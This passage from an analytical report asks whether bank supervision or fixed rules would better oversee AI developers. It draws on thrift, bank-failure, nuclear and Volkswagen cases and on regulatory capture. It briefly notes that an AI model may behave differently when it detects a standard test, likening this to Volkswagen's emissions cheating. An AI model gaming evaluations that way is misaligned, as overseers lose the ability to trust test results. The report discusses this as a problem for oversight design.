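| Total assets | Up 15–21% |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Core capital as a share of assets | Down about 1 percentage point |

Reported capital improved while core capital fell because thrifts counted more items such as goodwill and deferred losses, as the rules allowed. Checking only the reported ratio would therefore have given the false impression that these thrifts were getting safer. By the mid-1980s the average thrift had regulatory net worth of only about 3.5% of assets, so modest losses on the new loans could have made many of them insolvent.

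The experiment also comes unusually close to removing judgement while leaving the rules in place. In that system, examiners worked for Washington and mostly checked the books for technical breaches. The regional supervisors, most of whom resigned, assessed the quality of loans and managers and pressed boards to make changes. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of judgement, because examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many of the later ones were visits of less than a day.

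One detail favours fixed rules. Congress had recently let thrifts put up to 40% of their assets into commercial property loans, but only 3% into subsidiaries that could develop property themselves. After the supervisors left, commercial property lending grew much more than investment in these subsidiaries. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute the difference partly to the tighter limit, which apparently still restrained thrifts when they had little supervision.

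Oil could instead explain the increase in risk-taking, since much of the region depended on it. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state had much oil, and again found more risk-taking in Arkansas. The main result also held when they excluded Texas. Commercial banks in the region that resembled the thrifts but had other supervisors did not increase their risky lending.

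Kandrac and Schlusche estimated the consequences by measuring how much these kinds of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applying the result to the Dallas district. They attributed about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of about $5.4 billion, or over $10 billion in 2018 prices. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that each additional failure cost as much as the district's average failure. Delay also made failures more expensive. The odds that a failed thrift had already been below the 3% capital minimum a year before closure were about three times as high in the district as elsewhere. The minimum was a fixed rule, but it did little good until someone acted on the breach.

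In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent the Dallas district 250 staff for six weeks of intensive work, and the build-up of risk stopped. The visiting staff did not know the thrifts they were inspecting, which counts against the argument that officials need long acquaintance with a firm to be useful. They did, however, know how to recognise a bad property loan.

The study covers one region, at a time when thrifts had just gained permission to enter unfamiliar businesses. It measures the effect of losing nearly all supervision, so it is good evidence that some supervision is better than almost none, but it does not show whether a team of twenty reduces risk more than a team of ten.

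### Big banks in small districts

Hirtle and colleagues studied how much additional supervisory attention matters. The Federal Reserve has twelve districts, with boundaries that date from 1913, and supervisors in each concentrate on its largest banks. At the end of 2014, a bank with $25 billion in assets would have been about the second largest in the St Louis district but well outside the top five in the San Francisco district, where the fifth largest bank had $39 billion. Banks in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict.

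The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks in other districts that were not top-ranked. The sample included 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks between 1991 and 2014, plus their matches. The top-ranked banks had bad-loan rates about half a percentage point (about 25%) lower, and their return on assets varied about 40% less. The differences were largest in downturns. Both groups had similar profits and growth, so there was little sign that greater safety reduced lending.

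The finding on earnings is stronger than the one on loans. When the researchers controlled for conditions in each district, the difference in average bad-loan rates could easily have been due to chance, but the top-ranked banks' earnings were still clearly steadier. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more examiner hours reduces the volatility of earnings by 9–10%. By their calculation, this lowers a bank's risk of default by as much as additional capital worth 1.5 to 2% of its assets. That is a large effect, but hours are only a rough measure of attention, and Hirtle and colleagues advise caution about its size.

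The design assumes that being large within a district affects a bank only through supervision. A locally dominant bank might also attract better managers or more loyal customers. The researchers matched banks on local market share and, in a further check, on profits, growth and stock-market value, but they could not rule out these other effects. They also had to exclude the largest banks because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere was similar enough to compare. The biggest top-ranked bank in the matched sample had just under $100 billion in assets, so the study does not cover the largest banks, whose dedicated supervisory teams are the usual model for proposals to supervise AI developers.

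It is also unclear how the examiners helped. Top-ranked banks did not have more open matters requiring attention than the banks they were matched with, and they were no more likely to have a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Examiners' questions may have strengthened the banks' own risk managers, or examiners may have passed on good practice from other banks, but Hirtle and colleagues could not test either idea. The study therefore does not show which parts of the system another industry would need to copy.

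Examiners' hours are limited, so more time at one bank usually means less at another. In their article on resource allocation, Eisenbach and colleagues modelled how Federal Reserve supervisors make this choice and fitted the model to records of supervisors' hours. They found that supervision reduced risk and that large banks needed fewer hours per dollar of assets. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the largest banks, which they estimate raised the average bank's risk. The move may still have been sensible, because the failure of a very large bank does far more damage. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about what supervisors were trying to achieve, so they are less direct evidence than a comparison of matched banks.

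### Closed offices and stricter supervisors

Agencies sometimes close field offices, which leaves nearby banks with more distant supervisors. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage studied these closures in *Does Bank Supervision Matter?* (2017), as did Gopalan, Kalda and Manela in a separate study. Hirtle and colleagues summarise both as finding that banks became riskier and less profitable after supervisors left. This fits the Dallas case, although the change was less extreme because the banks still had a supervisor. The main weakness of both studies is that agencies choose which offices to close. If they tend to close offices in declining areas, local banks might have deteriorated anyway.

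Granja and Leuz (2024), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied the opposite change. After the 2008 crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and stricter agencies took over its thrifts. The thrifts then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%, though many bankers would have predicted a decrease. The increase came mostly from thrifts with plenty of capital. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) describes the result as supervision prompting changes that corrected poor management and lending practices. The housing crash also gave thrifts reason to move out of mortgages, but Granja and Leuz concluded that this could not explain the whole increase.

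Correia and colleagues found that strictness had a drawback during the crisis itself. Some state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating. Timing partly determined which kind of examiner a bank had early in the crisis. That assignment had lasting effects because the agencies were soon so stretched that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

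Banks with the stricter examiners recognised more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an overall failure rate of only 3.4% in the main sample. US banks usually fail because a supervisor decides to close them, and the stricter examiners closed failing banks about a year sooner. The deposit insurance fund's losses on those failures were lower by around 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of about 23%. A study that counted only failures would therefore have wrongly rated the stricter examiners as worse.

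These banks also lent less, even in categories where few borrowers were defaulting. The two lending results are compatible because the effect of strict supervision depends partly on when it is applied. Making a healthy bank manage its loans better may help it lend more, but making a weak bank admit its losses in a crisis leaves it with less capital to lend against.

### What examiners learn

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examiners' ratings of banks contain information that outsiders lack. Even without such information, examiners might reduce risk simply because banks behave better when watched. The study covers 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. The researchers predicted each rating from the company's accounts, its previous rating and, where it had one, its share price,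 then measured how far the examiner's rating departed from the prediction.

The models explain 70–80% of the variation in ratings. Outsiders could not necessarily have predicted that much, because the models use the previous rating, which is confidential. Examiners' ratings differed more from the models' predictions when the examiners visited in person and when they worked closer to the bank, as one would expect if they were picking up private information. Visits mattered mainly at companies without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know least.

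However, the effects are small. On-site examination increased the size of the departure by an average of 0.027 of a grade, or about one extra one-grade change in every 37 examinations. Working within 50 miles of the bank had a similar effect. Going to the bank therefore rarely changed the grade, though it may have had benefits that the 1-to-5 rating does not capture, such as getting the bank to fix a problem before it affected the rating.

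A departure from the prediction is also not necessarily an improvement, because part of it reflects the examiner. Some examiners are consistently harsher than others, and Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Noisy Experts?* that bank examiners exercise significant discretion. Tomy (2026), discussing the study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, asked how anyone can measure that discretion.

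When an examiner gave a rating one grade worse than predicted, the company's assets later fell by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. This held after the researchers adjusted for how harsh each examiner usually was, so banks do respond to unexpected criticism. After an unexpectedly good rating, bad loans increased by about 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3%. If examiners had been lenient because they knew something good about the bank, its loans should have done better. Either some of the leniency was a mistake, or the bank treated it as permission to take more risk.

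Strictness also varied over time. On average, ratings were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, when they were over a quarter of a grade better than the model predicted. They were strictest in 2014, after Congress and the agencies had tightened the rules, and became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues describe this as leniency in booms followed by severity after crises. But the leniency in 2008 looks more like forbearance than complacency, because it came during a crisis. *Is there cyclical bias in bank holding company risk ratings?* (Curry, Fissel and Hanweck, 2008) found some evidence of examiner bias over the business cycle in an earlier period, 1986 to 2003.

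### The cross-country evidence

The best-known evidence against relying on official supervisors comes from comparing countries. For *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Barth, Caprio and Levine (2004) surveyed regulators in 107 countries. They built one index of supervisors' legal powers, such as whether they can make a bank suspend its dividends, and another of private monitoring, including outside audits and disclosure to investors. Countries that gave their supervisors more power did not generally have sounder or better-developed banks, but those that forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave investors reasons to use it tended to do better. Barth and colleagues called the results tentative but warned against depending too heavily on direct government supervision.

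Later tests partly support the earlier findings. In *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending*, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) surveyed firms in 37 countries about whether corrupt bank officials made it harder to borrow. Stronger private monitoring reduced the problem, but stronger supervisory powers did not. In *Do Bank Regulation, Supervision and Monitoring Enhance or Impede Bank Efficiency?*, Barth, Lin and colleagues (2013) studied banks in 72 countries and found that stronger official powers were associated with more efficient banks only where the supervisor was independent.

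These studies have their own selection problem, because a country may give supervisors more power after a banking crisis. They also measure powers in law, which officials may seldom use. The American studies instead measure how much attention banks receive under laws that already give examiners considerable power. Both sets of results could be right, because adding powers to a statute may achieve little in a country with weak institutions, while more examiner hours may help where banks expect examiners to follow through.

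Private monitoring can also depend on supervisors, because the accounts investors rely on can reflect examiners' work that they don't see. Correia and colleagues found that banks, especially troubled ones, often corrected their published accounts just after an examination. At banks that later failed, these corrections explain up to half of the fall in reported capital over the five years before failure.

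Private monitoring is a weaker alternative to supervision for AI developers than for banks. A bank's uninsured creditors have a reason to read its accounts because they lose money if it fails. People harmed by the misuse of an AI model may have no dealings with its developer, and the developer's investors may prefer an early release. Those investors also have no standard reports on a model's safety to read.

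### Rare disasters, better rules and who does the research

The American studies are good at estimating average effects on common outcomes, such as bad loans, lending and swings in profit. Hirtle and colleagues could not use bank failures as a measure because too few of the banks they compared had failed. Disasters at AI companies would be even harder to study. In the earlier cost example, examiners would have covered their cost by cutting the yearly chance of an accident from, say, 1% to 0.64%. A thousand years of records would include about ten accidents without examiners and six with them, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

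Researchers can study warning signs instead, but they need to know the signs are reliable. Kandrac and Schlusche could treat commercial property loans as a warning sign because these loans had raised the odds of failure at hundreds of other thrifts. Nobody has a comparable record linking, for example, a skipped test of an AI model to a catastrophe.

The studies also do not test supervision against a better rule. In the Dallas case the rules stayed the same, so the results show what supervisors added to those rules. If Congress had limited commercial property loans to 10% of assets instead of 40%, the loss of supervisors might have mattered much less. Tarullo also points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so a fall in bad loans does not show whether examiners did too little or too much.

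Most of this research comes from people who work for the supervisors. When they wrote, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser were at the New York Fed, Kandrac and Schlusche were at the Federal Reserve Board, and all four researchers behind the 2026 study of ratings worked in the Federal Reserve System, as did two of the three who studied failing banks. Most of them used confidential ratings or time records, so outsiders cannot check the results. It is somewhat reassuring that they published unflattering findings about leniency and inconsistency. Kandrac and Schlusche also relied mainly on the thrifts' own financial reports, and the university researchers who studied office closures and the abolished regulator reached broadly similar conclusions.

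### Findings that could carry over to AI developers

The result most likely to apply to AI is that firms take more risk when supervision disappears just as a profitable new activity opens up. Thrifts in the 1980s had new freedoms, regulators who had not yet adapted their rules, and insured depositors with little reason to worry. AI developers have no insured deposits, but they too could gain from taking risks while outsiders bear much of the harm. Thrifts also improved their reported capital while their core capital fell, which is a reason not to rely on safety figures that developers calculate themselves.

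Bank examiners seem to contribute most when outsiders have little information. This supports giving officials access to AI developers' internal deployment, which the public learns little about. It is a weaker argument for posting officials in developers' offices, because visits seldom changed a bank's rating. Hirtle and colleagues found lower bad-loan rates in property and business lending but not in consumer lending. They suggest this may be because lenders judge consumers largely by credit scores, which leaves less for an examiner's judgement to add. AI safety has no equivalent score, so examiners' judgement may add more there.

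The size of these effects is unlikely to carry over to AI developers. Adding 20% more examiner hours may not make a developer safer by the amount estimated for a mid-sized bank. With perhaps six developers, there will be too few to form a matched comparison group or to average out one bad examiner's mistakes. The same examiners might also grow lenient towards the whole industry at once, as bank examiners did in 2008.

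Bank examiners' skill may be the hardest thing to transfer to AI oversight. The examiners in these studies looked mostly for bad loans, a danger their predecessors had dealt with for more than a century. An examiner at an AI developer would have to recognise dangers that have not yet caused a disaster, and the studies do not measure how well examiners can do that.

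## Failures under examiners and failures under fixed rules

Disasters are too rare for most statistical studies, so the best evidence about them comes from investigators' reports on individual failures. These reports explain how a problem grew and what officials did about it. They are much less useful for judging how often examiners or rules succeed.

### The limits of case reports

When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, US law requires the regulator's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate and report on it. Most of these reports concern small banks, because governments have usually rescued large ones. Six official reports on the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic therefore gave the public what Tarullo describes as essentially its first look at how examiners supervise larger banks.

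Every such report starts from a failure, so when examiners persuade a bank to drop a dangerous strategy, no investigator writes it up and the bank just appears well managed. The record on fixed rules is also incomplete, because a company that cheats on a test without getting caught leaves no case to study.

Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its staff's review of Silicon Valley Bank acknowledges this and notes that the staff had only about six weeks to write the report. The staff could interview examiners and read internal messages, but Tarullo finds very little in the published reports about what examiners said to one another. An outsider often cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and lost the argument. Agencies that investigate themselves may also have reasons to protect some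 people or blame others.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. When investment boomed, these customers deposited so much money that the bank roughly quadrupled in size within a few years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, while the median for similar banks was 33%. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, about twice the share for the industry, which gave those depositors good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

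The bank put much of this money into long-dated bonds backed by the government or its agencies. The bonds carried almost no risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bonds that the bank intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates cut their value by roughly 6%. Accounting rules let the bank ignore these losses unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported equity of $15 billion, but Tarullo cites an estimate that its equity was minus $3 billion at market prices.

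On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* puts withdrawals before the failure of Washington Mutual in 2008 at $19 billion over 16 days. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March. The inspector general's office estimated the insurance fund's loss at $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific, a legal research site.

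The panic spread to Signature, which relied heavily on cryptocurrency businesses and closed on 12 March. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, veridelisi's summary of FDIC research, reports that Signature's top depositors held 62% of its deposits, compared with 39% at Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC, which supervised Signature, partly blamed unfilled posts and inexperienced examiners for its own poor oversight. First Republic failed on 1 May. It had fewer uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates, and Tarullo sees a case that it would have survived without the earlier failures. The three banks therefore should not count as three independent failures of supervision.

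### What the examiners missed

Examiners misjudged how stable Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were. Their standard measure of stable deposits excluded some kinds of volatile funding, such as deposits brought in by brokers, but included the bank's very large business accounts. In May 2021 they gave the bank the top rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. Rosengren and Comati observe that in 2009, when the bank had $12.8 billion in assets, it already held $6.3 billion in largely uninsured deposits payable on demand, which was unusual for a bank of its size. Examiners also seem not to have considered that customers in one industry might all need their cash at once, as began to happen when venture investment fell in 2022.

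The high rating then discouraged the scrutiny that might have corrected it. Under Federal Reserve guidelines for banks with less than $100 billion in assets, examiners were to look only lightly at areas that seemed low-risk or well managed. One person typically covered liquidity, interest rates and the investment portfolio, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review. Scheduled examiner hours fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even as the bank grew.

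When the bank passed $100 billion in 2021, a team of 20 replaced one of about eight. Within months, the new team and specialists from elsewhere in the Federal Reserve found basic weaknesses in the bank's liquidity management and issued six notices. This supports the case for more and better-qualified examiners, but the larger team still misjudged the danger, telling the bank in August 2022 that it held a sufficient buffer. The safety of government-backed bonds apparently reassured the examiners, although higher interest rates had reduced their market value.

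Strong profits also reassured the examiners. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that examiners of large banks weigh future risks alongside current financial results.

Outsiders could see much of the danger. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the bank's regulatory filings were enough to show that it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that banks publish their unrealised losses on securities, yet no rating agency had downgraded this one. Examiners and investors both had the figures but failed to see how quickly depositors might leave, so a lack of private access was not the main obstacle.

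### What they saw and did not pursue

The bank had 31 open notices when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Thirteen of those on the Federal Reserve's published list concern technology, data or information security, six concern liquidity, and only one concerns interest-rate risk. Examiners issued that one in November 2022, less than four months before the failure.

The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate exposure on and off since 2017. Examiners noted deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but raised most of them only as advice. In April 2022 the bank's managers changed their model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing what the bank owned or owed.

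Liquidity is the clearest example of known trouble. From July 2022 a federal rule required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals its own model estimated for 30 days of a crisis. The bank fell short immediately, and by the end of August the gap was about $18 billion. Managers and examiners called the gap "operational" because they blamed it on the bank's poor arrangements for raising cash quickly. The reviewers later concluded that the bank had apparently broken the rule and that examiners should have demanded immediate action. In October managers changed two assumptions in the model. One change cut the requirement by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. Examiners knew about the changes and planned to assess them in a horizontal examination in 2023.

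The examiners were just as patient when the chief risk officer left in April 2022 and the bank took until December to fill the post. A federal rule required the bank to have a chief risk officer. After consulting officials in Washington, the examiners decided not to cite a breach because the bank was looking for a replacement.

Escalation was also slow. Examiners considered a downgrade in November 2021, but officials in Washington let them postpone the rating for six months while they gathered evidence. They did not issue it until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding that never reached the bank. In mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve Board on rising interest rates and named the bank as a large firm with significant risks.

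Investigators disagree about why the examiners hesitated. The Federal Reserve's reviewers blamed a culture of consensus, reluctance to contradict a recent good rating, and pressure from earlier leaders to gather more evidence and reduce the burden on banks. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the inspector general's office was more critical of staff and did not blame this change in culture, but Tarullo takes the same findings as a sign that leaders had made formal action harder. GAO concluded in April 2023 that officials had identified problems and failed to escalate them in time.

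The officials who oversaw the examiners did not notice the problem either. In 2022, Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "strong" and praised the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank.

### What other rules would have caught

Congress relaxed the requirements for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve revised its rules to match in 2019. The reviewers estimated how the bank would have fared under the older rules, which would have applied to it because of its foreign business. The table combines the Federal Reserve's estimates with the results of rules already in force.

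| Requirement | Did it apply in early 2023? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own 30-day liquidity test | Yes, since July 2022 | Failed, about $18 billion short in August 2022 |
| Full liquidity coverage ratio (at least 100%) | No, but it would have under the older rules | Failed, at 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Reduced version of the same ratio | Not until late 2023 | Passed, at 102–103% |
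| Main capital ratio (at least 7%, including a buffer) | Yes | Passed, at 12.1% |
| The same ratio after losses on bonds available for sale | No, but it would have under the older rules | Passed, at 10.4% |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it might lose in 30 days under standard assumptions. Had the full requirement applied to Silicon Valley Bank, the bank would have fallen just below it in March 2022, a year before it failed, and would have had to publish the ratio every quarter. The rule would have been more useful as a warning than as a source of cash, because the shortfall in February 2023 was about $14 billion, a tenth of what depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw.

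The older capital rule would have helped less. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature had both opted out of counting unrealised losses in their capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Without that option, Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower but still well above the minimum. The much larger losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity would still not have counted. Earlier stress tests might have missed the danger too, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years assumed a recession with low interest rates. Because reported capital stayed high, the law that forces regulators to act as a bank's capital falls was never triggered.

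The reviewers believed that the older requirements would have made the bank more resilient. But the ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) noted that they conceded stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". Kupiec goes further and argues that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. A year's warning from the full liquidity rule would have been valuable, but someone would still have had to act on it, and examiners had accepted an excuse when the bank was already failing one liquidity rule.

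### The checklist problem

Tarullo traces some missed risks to agency leaders' efforts to make examiners more rigorous. Leaders cannot watch examiners all day, so they set priorities. They have good reason to, since they see reports from every bank and may spot a trend that one team would miss. But each new priority joins those already in force, and managers check that every team has covered them all, so the priorities become a checklist over time.

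Suppose the list has 20 items and an examiner notices a risk that is not on it. Investigating it might take a month away from the listed items, and superiors will notice if one of those is incomplete. If the examiner builds a case, superiors might reject it, and a bank that hears about the rejection may start to ignore the examiner's other requests. If the examiner leaves the risk alone, the bank will probably survive. If the bank fails, the examiner can show that the team did what its leaders asked.

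Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this, in what he calls an unscientific exercise. They generally answered that a bank's failure is unlikely and distant, while ignoring the agency's priorities hurts an examiner's career immediately.

Each person behaves sensibly, yet nobody examines the unlisted risks, which are a main reason for having examiners as well as rules. Leaders who care deeply about safety can make this worse by adding items to the list. The list can also make examiners too strict. To show that they have covered an item, they may issue notices about minor faults, or insist on one approved process when the bank's own works just as well.

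Silicon Valley Bank only partly fits this account. Thirteen notices about technology and one about interest rates are roughly what a checklist might produce. But interest-rate risk was already on the list, under the market-risk part of the CAMELS rating, and examiners rated it satisfactory each year without examining it thoroughly. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* also records a plan in August 2022 to make interest-rate risk an official watch area. The checklist problem is therefore a plausible way for supervision to fail, but nobody has measured how often supervision fails this way.

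### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Inspectors who work on site can also overlook physical damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, in March 2002, when a crew repairing a cracked tube on top of the reactor found a cavity about the size of a football in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from melting.

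The corrosion had probably continued for at least four years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that workers had to keep replacing them. In 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. Inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not connect them with damage to the vessel.

The NRC's routine inspection programme did not direct inspectors to check the lid, which is hard to reach while a reactor is running. Leakage from unidentified sources also stayed well below the plant's limit of one gallon a minute. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had regarded the operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. Inspectors therefore had little reason to look more closely, much as examiners did at Silicon Valley Bank because of its top liquidity rating.

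Senior NRC officials had a better chance to find the damage. After another plant reported dangerous cracks in similar tubes in 2001, the agency asked vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. The lining held, so the delay caused no accident, but a binding deadline would probably have exposed the cavity more than six weeks earlier.

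### Top-rated mortgage securities

Before 2008, American capital rules left much of the judgement about mortgage securities to credit rating agencies. Under a 2001 rule, an ordinary home loan had a risk weight of 50%, while a security backed by such loans had a weight of 20% if it carried one of the two highest ratings. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of home loans, but $1.6 million to hold the same amount of those securities. The difference had some logic, because other investors would take the first losses if borrowers defaulted.

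The low charge depended on accurate ratings, and the agencies had not allowed for a steep nationwide fall in house prices. Issuers also paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies. Banks needed 60% less capital if they held mortgages as top-rated securities instead of loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

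Many of these downgraded securities eventually repaid most of what they owed. But $1.6 million of capital covers a fall in value of only 1.6%, and the market prices of many fell much further in 2008. Banks had also set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities. Tarullo notes that when these companies ran short of cash, some banks rescued them without any contractual duty, apparently to protect their own reputations. As with informal credit lines, a rule based on contracts would have missed that risk.

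No regulator's check exposed the weakness in the ratings. A few investors studied the underlying loans and bet against the securities, but most people found out in 2007, when defaults rose and the agencies began downgrading securities in large numbers.

This does not test fixed rules alone, because the large banks had examiners too. Tarullo reports a fair degree of consensus that inadequate and outdated rules were mainly to blame, along with the banks' own risk management. Examiners could have challenged the banks' holdings, but they would have been questioning assets that their own agencies' rules treated as nearly safe. Tarullo also quotes the Basel Committee, which warned after the 2023 failures that rules can give supervisors false comfort and leave them less able to intervene until a bank breaks one.

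### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a US limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and damage lungs. Laboratories tested each model by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road. The company sold nearly 500,000 of these cars in the United States from the 2009 to 2015 model years, and about 11 million worldwide.

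Regulators learned of the problem from outsiders. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show that diesels could be clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who tested three diesel cars in ordinary driving in 2013 using portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. The group published the results in May 2014.

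Californian and federal regulators then questioned the company for more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but further tests in California showed that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models, the company admitted what the software did. The affair eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion. Officials' discretion over approvals helped produce the confession, but the penalties rested on a written rule, an existing US ban on devices that defeat emission controls. The violation went undetected until someone measured the exhaust on a road.

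An examiner inside Volkswagen might have found the software earlier. The company admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that employees had begun designing the software in 2006, so there were people and documents to find. But those employees were hiding it, and an examiner who only asked about emissions would probably have received the same laboratory results as everyone else.

Volkswagen broke US law with cars that only appeared to comply. Other European diesels are a closer example of real compliance without safety. In 2014 the same research group found that a sample of modern diesel cars emitted, on average, seven times the European limit on the road. European law let manufacturers reduce pollution controls to protect the engine, and many interpreted this exception broadly, though courts later narrowed it.

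Governments responded mainly by improving the tests. From 2017 the European Union required new vehicle models to pass a test on real roads. The US Environmental Protection Agency said it would add tests without telling manufacturers in advance what they were. Defenders of fixed rules propose this kind of secret testing as an answer to gaming.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Main causes | Who exposed the problem |
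|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Examiners misjudged the deposits and did not act firmly on weaknesses they knew about. | Depositors, who fled after the bank announced a loss |
| Davis-Besse | Inspectors missed the corrosion, and officials agreed to delay an inspection for cracks. | A repair crew |
| Mortgage securities | Banks met a capital rule that relied on poor ratings. | A few investors, then rising defaults |
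| Volkswagen | The company designed its cars to pass a predictable test. | University engineers testing cars on the road |

The responsible officials did not expose the problem first in any of these cases. This is partly a selection effect, since problems that officials catch early rarely become famous. Still, the cases give reason to doubt that access is enough to reveal an unseen risk. Davis-Besse had inspectors on site, and much of Silicon Valley Bank's weakness was visible in its published accounts. Officials spent too much effort on how well each company appeared to manage its risks, when they needed to examine the reactor lid and ask how depositors would behave in a panic.

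Failure to act on a known risk is mainly a danger of supervision, because officials have discretion over when to act and can delay. Deadlines and automatic penalties would limit that discretion, but they work only if they are tied to the right measure and officials enforce them. At Silicon Valley Bank, the law that requires regulators to intervene relied on a capital ratio that stayed high, and examiners excused the bank's breach of the liquidity rule.

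Fixed rules typically fail when a company complies with them but its product is still unsafe, and outsiders are sometimes better placed than examiners to discover this. The West Virginia engineers needed only some cars, a road and portable instruments. Researchers can test an AI model in a similar way once it is on sale, which is useful because a model may behave differently when it detects a standard test. They cannot test a model that is deployed only internally unless the developer grants them access or the law requires it.

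## Evidence on regulatory capture

Bank examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank months to fix problems that needed urgent attention, and nuclear officials let Davis-Besse put off an inspection. Such leniency may reflect regulatory capture, in which regulators put the interests of the firms they oversee above those of the public. Capture is hard to prove because a lenient official may be overworked, badly informed or right to be lenient. Tarullo observes that the stated purpose of bank supervision is so general that critics can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure. Researchers therefore look for leniency that varies with something irrelevant to safety, such as an official's job prospects.

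### Four routes to capture

| Route | How it would work | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | Officials favour a firm that might hire them, or one they used to work for. | Officials become stricter when they lose the chance of an industry job. |
| Shared outlook | Daily contact leads examiners to see problems as the firm's managers do. | Examiners grow more lenient the longer they stay, and newcomers find faults they had stopped noticing. |
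| Information | The regulator relies on data and explanations that the firm selects. | Official findings match the firm's own analysis until independent data contradict it. |
| Politics | Elected officials want the firm to prosper and press the regulator to go easy. | Leniency rises with local unemployment or political pressure while the firm's condition stays the same. |

Researchers know most about the role of careers in regulatory capture, because job moves are usually easier to trace than changes in outlook. The best evidence on regulators' dependence on companies for information comes from single cases. Volkswagen's cars passed regulators' laboratory tests, but engineers found high emissions when they measured exhaust on the road. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners postponed their review of managers' changes to a liquidity model. These cases show that such dependence exists but not how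 common it is.

### Jobs in the industry

If examiners trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for banks when their agency is being strict. But strictness might also make them more employable, because banks under pressure need people who understand the rules. Economists call this second idea "regulatory schooling". This incentive also carries a risk, because officials who expect to sell their expertise may prefer complicated rules.

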